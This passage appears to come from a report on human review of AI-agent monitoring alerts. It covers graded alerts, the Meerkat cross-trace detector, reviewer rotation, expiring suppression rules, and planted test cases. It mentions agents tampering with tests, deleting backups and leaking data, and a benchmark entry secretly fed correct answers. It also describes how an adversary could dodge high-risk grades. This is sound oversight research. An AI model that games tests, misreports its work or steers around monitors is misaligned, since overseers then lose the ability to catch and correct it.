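Alert filters must also keep working as conditions change. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* recommends that developers test filters on data collected after the training data, report how performance declines over time, and compare filters at the same miss rate. Unless the miss rates match, the filter that removes the most alerts looks best, even if some of those alerts were real.

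### Better alerts

Reviewers who discount unreliable alerts need a reason to take some of them more seriously. Graded alerts, which show how likely each one is to be true, can provide that reason. Suppose ten of 1,000 alerts are real, and the monitor marks 100 as "likely", including eight of the real ones. About 8% of the "likely" alerts are then true, compared with 0.2% of the rest. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a review, only the "likely" alerts are worth examining.

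In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, students responded far more often to more reliable alarms, which suggests that people would respond to such grades. But a low grade also gives reviewers official permission to ignore an alert, and an adversary who knows what earns a low grade can aim for it. Grades also require a monitor with meaningful scores, and METR's monitors seldom used the middle of their scale.

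Supporting evidence can help keep reviewers checking alerts of any grade. When Manzey's students could open an image that showed within a few seconds whether an alarm was real, they kept checking even though nine alarms in ten were false. An alert about deleted backups could similarly show the user's original request next to the command the agent ran, so the reviewer doesn't have to search for them. But an explanation that the agent wrote makes a check faster without making it more reliable, so the evidence should come from records that the agent can't alter.

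Some misconduct never produces an alert that is convincing on its own. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 is being used for an attack, and one session from an account shows a sign that is three times as common in attacks as in harmless work. The chance of an attack is still only about 3 in 10,000, so a reviewer would be right to move on. If five sessions from the account each show a different sign of that strength, and the signs are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 243 and the chance is about 2.4%. That justifies a review if missing an attack is 100 times as bad as doing the review. But if all five signs have the same innocent cause, such as an unusual job, they amount to one sign, and counting them separately creates a very convincing false alarm.

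*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, presents Meerkat, a system that looks for sets of AI activity records that break a rule together, even if each record looks harmless. It groups similar records into clusters, which an AI agent then searches. This could expose an attacker who spreads the work across several accounts, a pattern that grouping records by account would miss.

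In one set of tests, six related requests were hidden among about 120 or 600 harmless conversations. Stein and colleagues scored each method by average precision, which is 1 if it ranks all the harmful conversations above the harmless ones. In the larger set of biology cases, a monitor that read each conversation separately scored close to 0, while Meerkat scored 0.14 with the model Qwen3.5. That is a real improvement, but a reviewer working down Meerkat's list would still open many harmless conversations.

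The search also takes a lot of computing. On one hard cybersecurity case, Meerkat succeeded in 10% of runs at the lowest reasoning effort and in 50% when the model used 13 times as many reasoning tokens. Extra reasoning helped less with reward hacking, which is often visible in a single record.

Meerkat has also detected misconduct outside constructed tests. Stein and colleagues ran it on 364 records from the top entry in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public contest for coding agents, and found that the entrant's software was secretly giving the agent correct answers. When they replaced the affected results with those of the next-best entry that used the same model, the pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7%, and the entry dropped to 14th place.

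Grouping also saves reviewers' attention, because one case built from five sessions replaces five weak alerts. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work before submitting all of it for approval. A reviewer can then see how the steps combine, but this approach suits only work that the company can undo.

### Changing who decides, and for how long

Organisations can also change the conditions in which people review alerts. Researchers have tested some of these changes, but with people doing visual searches rather than reviewing AI agents.

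| Measure | Cause of dismissal it addresses | Support for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation and enforced breaks | Tiredness and habituation | Mitchell and colleagues recommend both | Loss of local knowledge |
| Blind second review | One reviewer's personal habits | Laboratory tests with mixed results | Up to twice the reviewing time |
| Different reviewers for different threats | Missing rare targets | A laboratory test in which misses fell | Several people must read each case |
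| Expiry dates on suppression rules | Written rules that have gone out of date | Reasoning from how such rules fail | Regular renewal work |
| Recorded reasons for dismissal | Dismissal without examination | Reasoning, plus a related recommendation by Mitchell and colleagues | Extra time on every alert |

Rotating reviewers brings in people who haven't yet learned which alerts to ignore, like the new nurses who responded fastest in Bonafide and colleagues' study. But a newcomer also doesn't know that the maintenance software scans the network at 2 a.m., and will waste time investigating the alerts this triggers. A colleague may explain the scan on the first day, along with every other alert that "always turns out to be nothing", and so pass on the habit of dismissing them.

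Mitchell and colleagues also recommend having an agent's work reviewed by someone who doesn't benefit from approving it. A developer with a deadline, even a well-rested one, has a reason to let a paused task continue.

A second reviewer, like a second monitor, helps only if the two make different mistakes. The evidence on how often people do is mixed. Chen and Howe note that in the 2007 luggage experiments, when one searcher missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* describes a laboratory mammogram task in which working in pairs significantly reduced misses, and an experiment in which misses fell when different people looked for different kinds of target. When reviewing AI agents' work, one person might look only for data leaving the company and another only for tampering with tests.

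The second reviewer, like an auditor, shouldn't see the first reviewer's verdict. Reviewing every alert twice would double the work, so a company could reserve second reviews for dismissals that would be especially harmful if wrong.

Suppression rules need a different remedy because they apply automatically until someone changes them. A rule that drops alerts about a backup program may be sensible when a security team writes it, but it stays in force after the program changes or an agent gains permission to run it. An expiry date forces somebody to decide again whether the rule should stay. Israel's "concept" in 1973 was a rule of this kind, and nobody was required to reconsider it when Egypt received new missiles.

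A good suppression rule would also be narrow. It could cover one program, one folder and one account, and expire as soon as the agent gets a new model or new permissions, since evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. People might approve renewals without reading them, as they do with other prompts. Requiring them to first review a few randomly chosen alerts that the rule has suppressed would make that harder and give them some evidence for the decision.

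A recorded reason does the same for a single dismissal. The reviewer writes down the fact that makes the alert harmless, such as the name of the person who asked for the deletion. "Looks routine" wouldn't count, because it describes the alert rather than something the reviewer checked. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar prompt at high-stakes moments, asking what assumption an approval depends on.

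Written reasons for dismissing alerts are also useful later. If investigators learn that an attacker used a certain excuse, they can find every alert that reviewers dismissed because of it. A company that trains its monitor on past verdicts could use only dismissals that cite a fact from outside the agent's own records, which would keep some of the reviewers' mistakes out of the training data. But people in a hurry will paste in a stock phrase, so someone has to check a few of the reasons. Writing them also takes time. At 30 seconds per alert, 100 alerts would add 50 minutes of work.

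### An illustration: 100 reviews a day

These measures draw on the same limited reviewer hours. Suppose a company has four reviewers who can each examine 25 cases a day, at fifteen minutes per case. Its monitor raises 1,000 alerts a day, ten of them real. It grades 100 alerts as high-risk, including eight of the real ones. Reviewers recognise 75% of the real cases they examine. These numbers are invented, and the split below is an example, not a recommendation.

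| Use of the reviews | Reviews per day | Real cases found on an ordinary day | Real cases found per day if an adversary avoids the high-risk grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk alerts, chosen at random | 70 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Other alerts, chosen at random | 15 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Sessions without an alert, chosen at random | 5 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Planted cases | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Spending all 100 reviews on high-risk alerts would find six real cases on an ordinary day, almost two more than this split finds. But the split lets the company discover that its grades have stopped working. If an adversary keeps all ten real cases out of the high-risk group, a company that reviews only high-risk alerts finds nothing, however long this goes on. With the split, it has about a 92% chance of finding at least one disguised case within 20 working days, as long as the disguise doesn't fool every reviewer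 every time.

The ten plants are harder to justify by the extra cases they help reviewers find. If the company spent those reviews on high-risk alerts, it would examine 80 of them instead of 70. To make up the difference, the plants would have to improve reviewers' recognition of real cases by about a seventh. In Becker and colleagues' eye-tracking experiment, plants improved detection by about a ninth, even though they made up a quarter of the images, compared with a tenth of the company's reviews.

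Plants are therefore mainly useful for measuring how often reviewers recognize misconduct. Ten plants a day add up to 200 in 20 working days, which is enough to estimate the recognition rate to within about 6 percentage points, provided that reviewers can't tell plants from real cases. If the rate fell from 75% to 50%, the company would probably notice within a week, because reviewers would catch about 25 of 50 plants instead of 37 or 38. Without plants, the company would see only a drop in confirmed misconduct, which could equally mean that the agents were behaving better.

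The number of real cases missed because of this split depends on how many high-risk alerts there are. If the monitor put the same eight real cases among only 70 high-risk alerts, reviewers could examine all 70 and still have 30 reviews left. Using those 30 on the remaining alerts would find one more real case about every 20 days, so the company would miss very few by using them for random checks and planted alerts instead.
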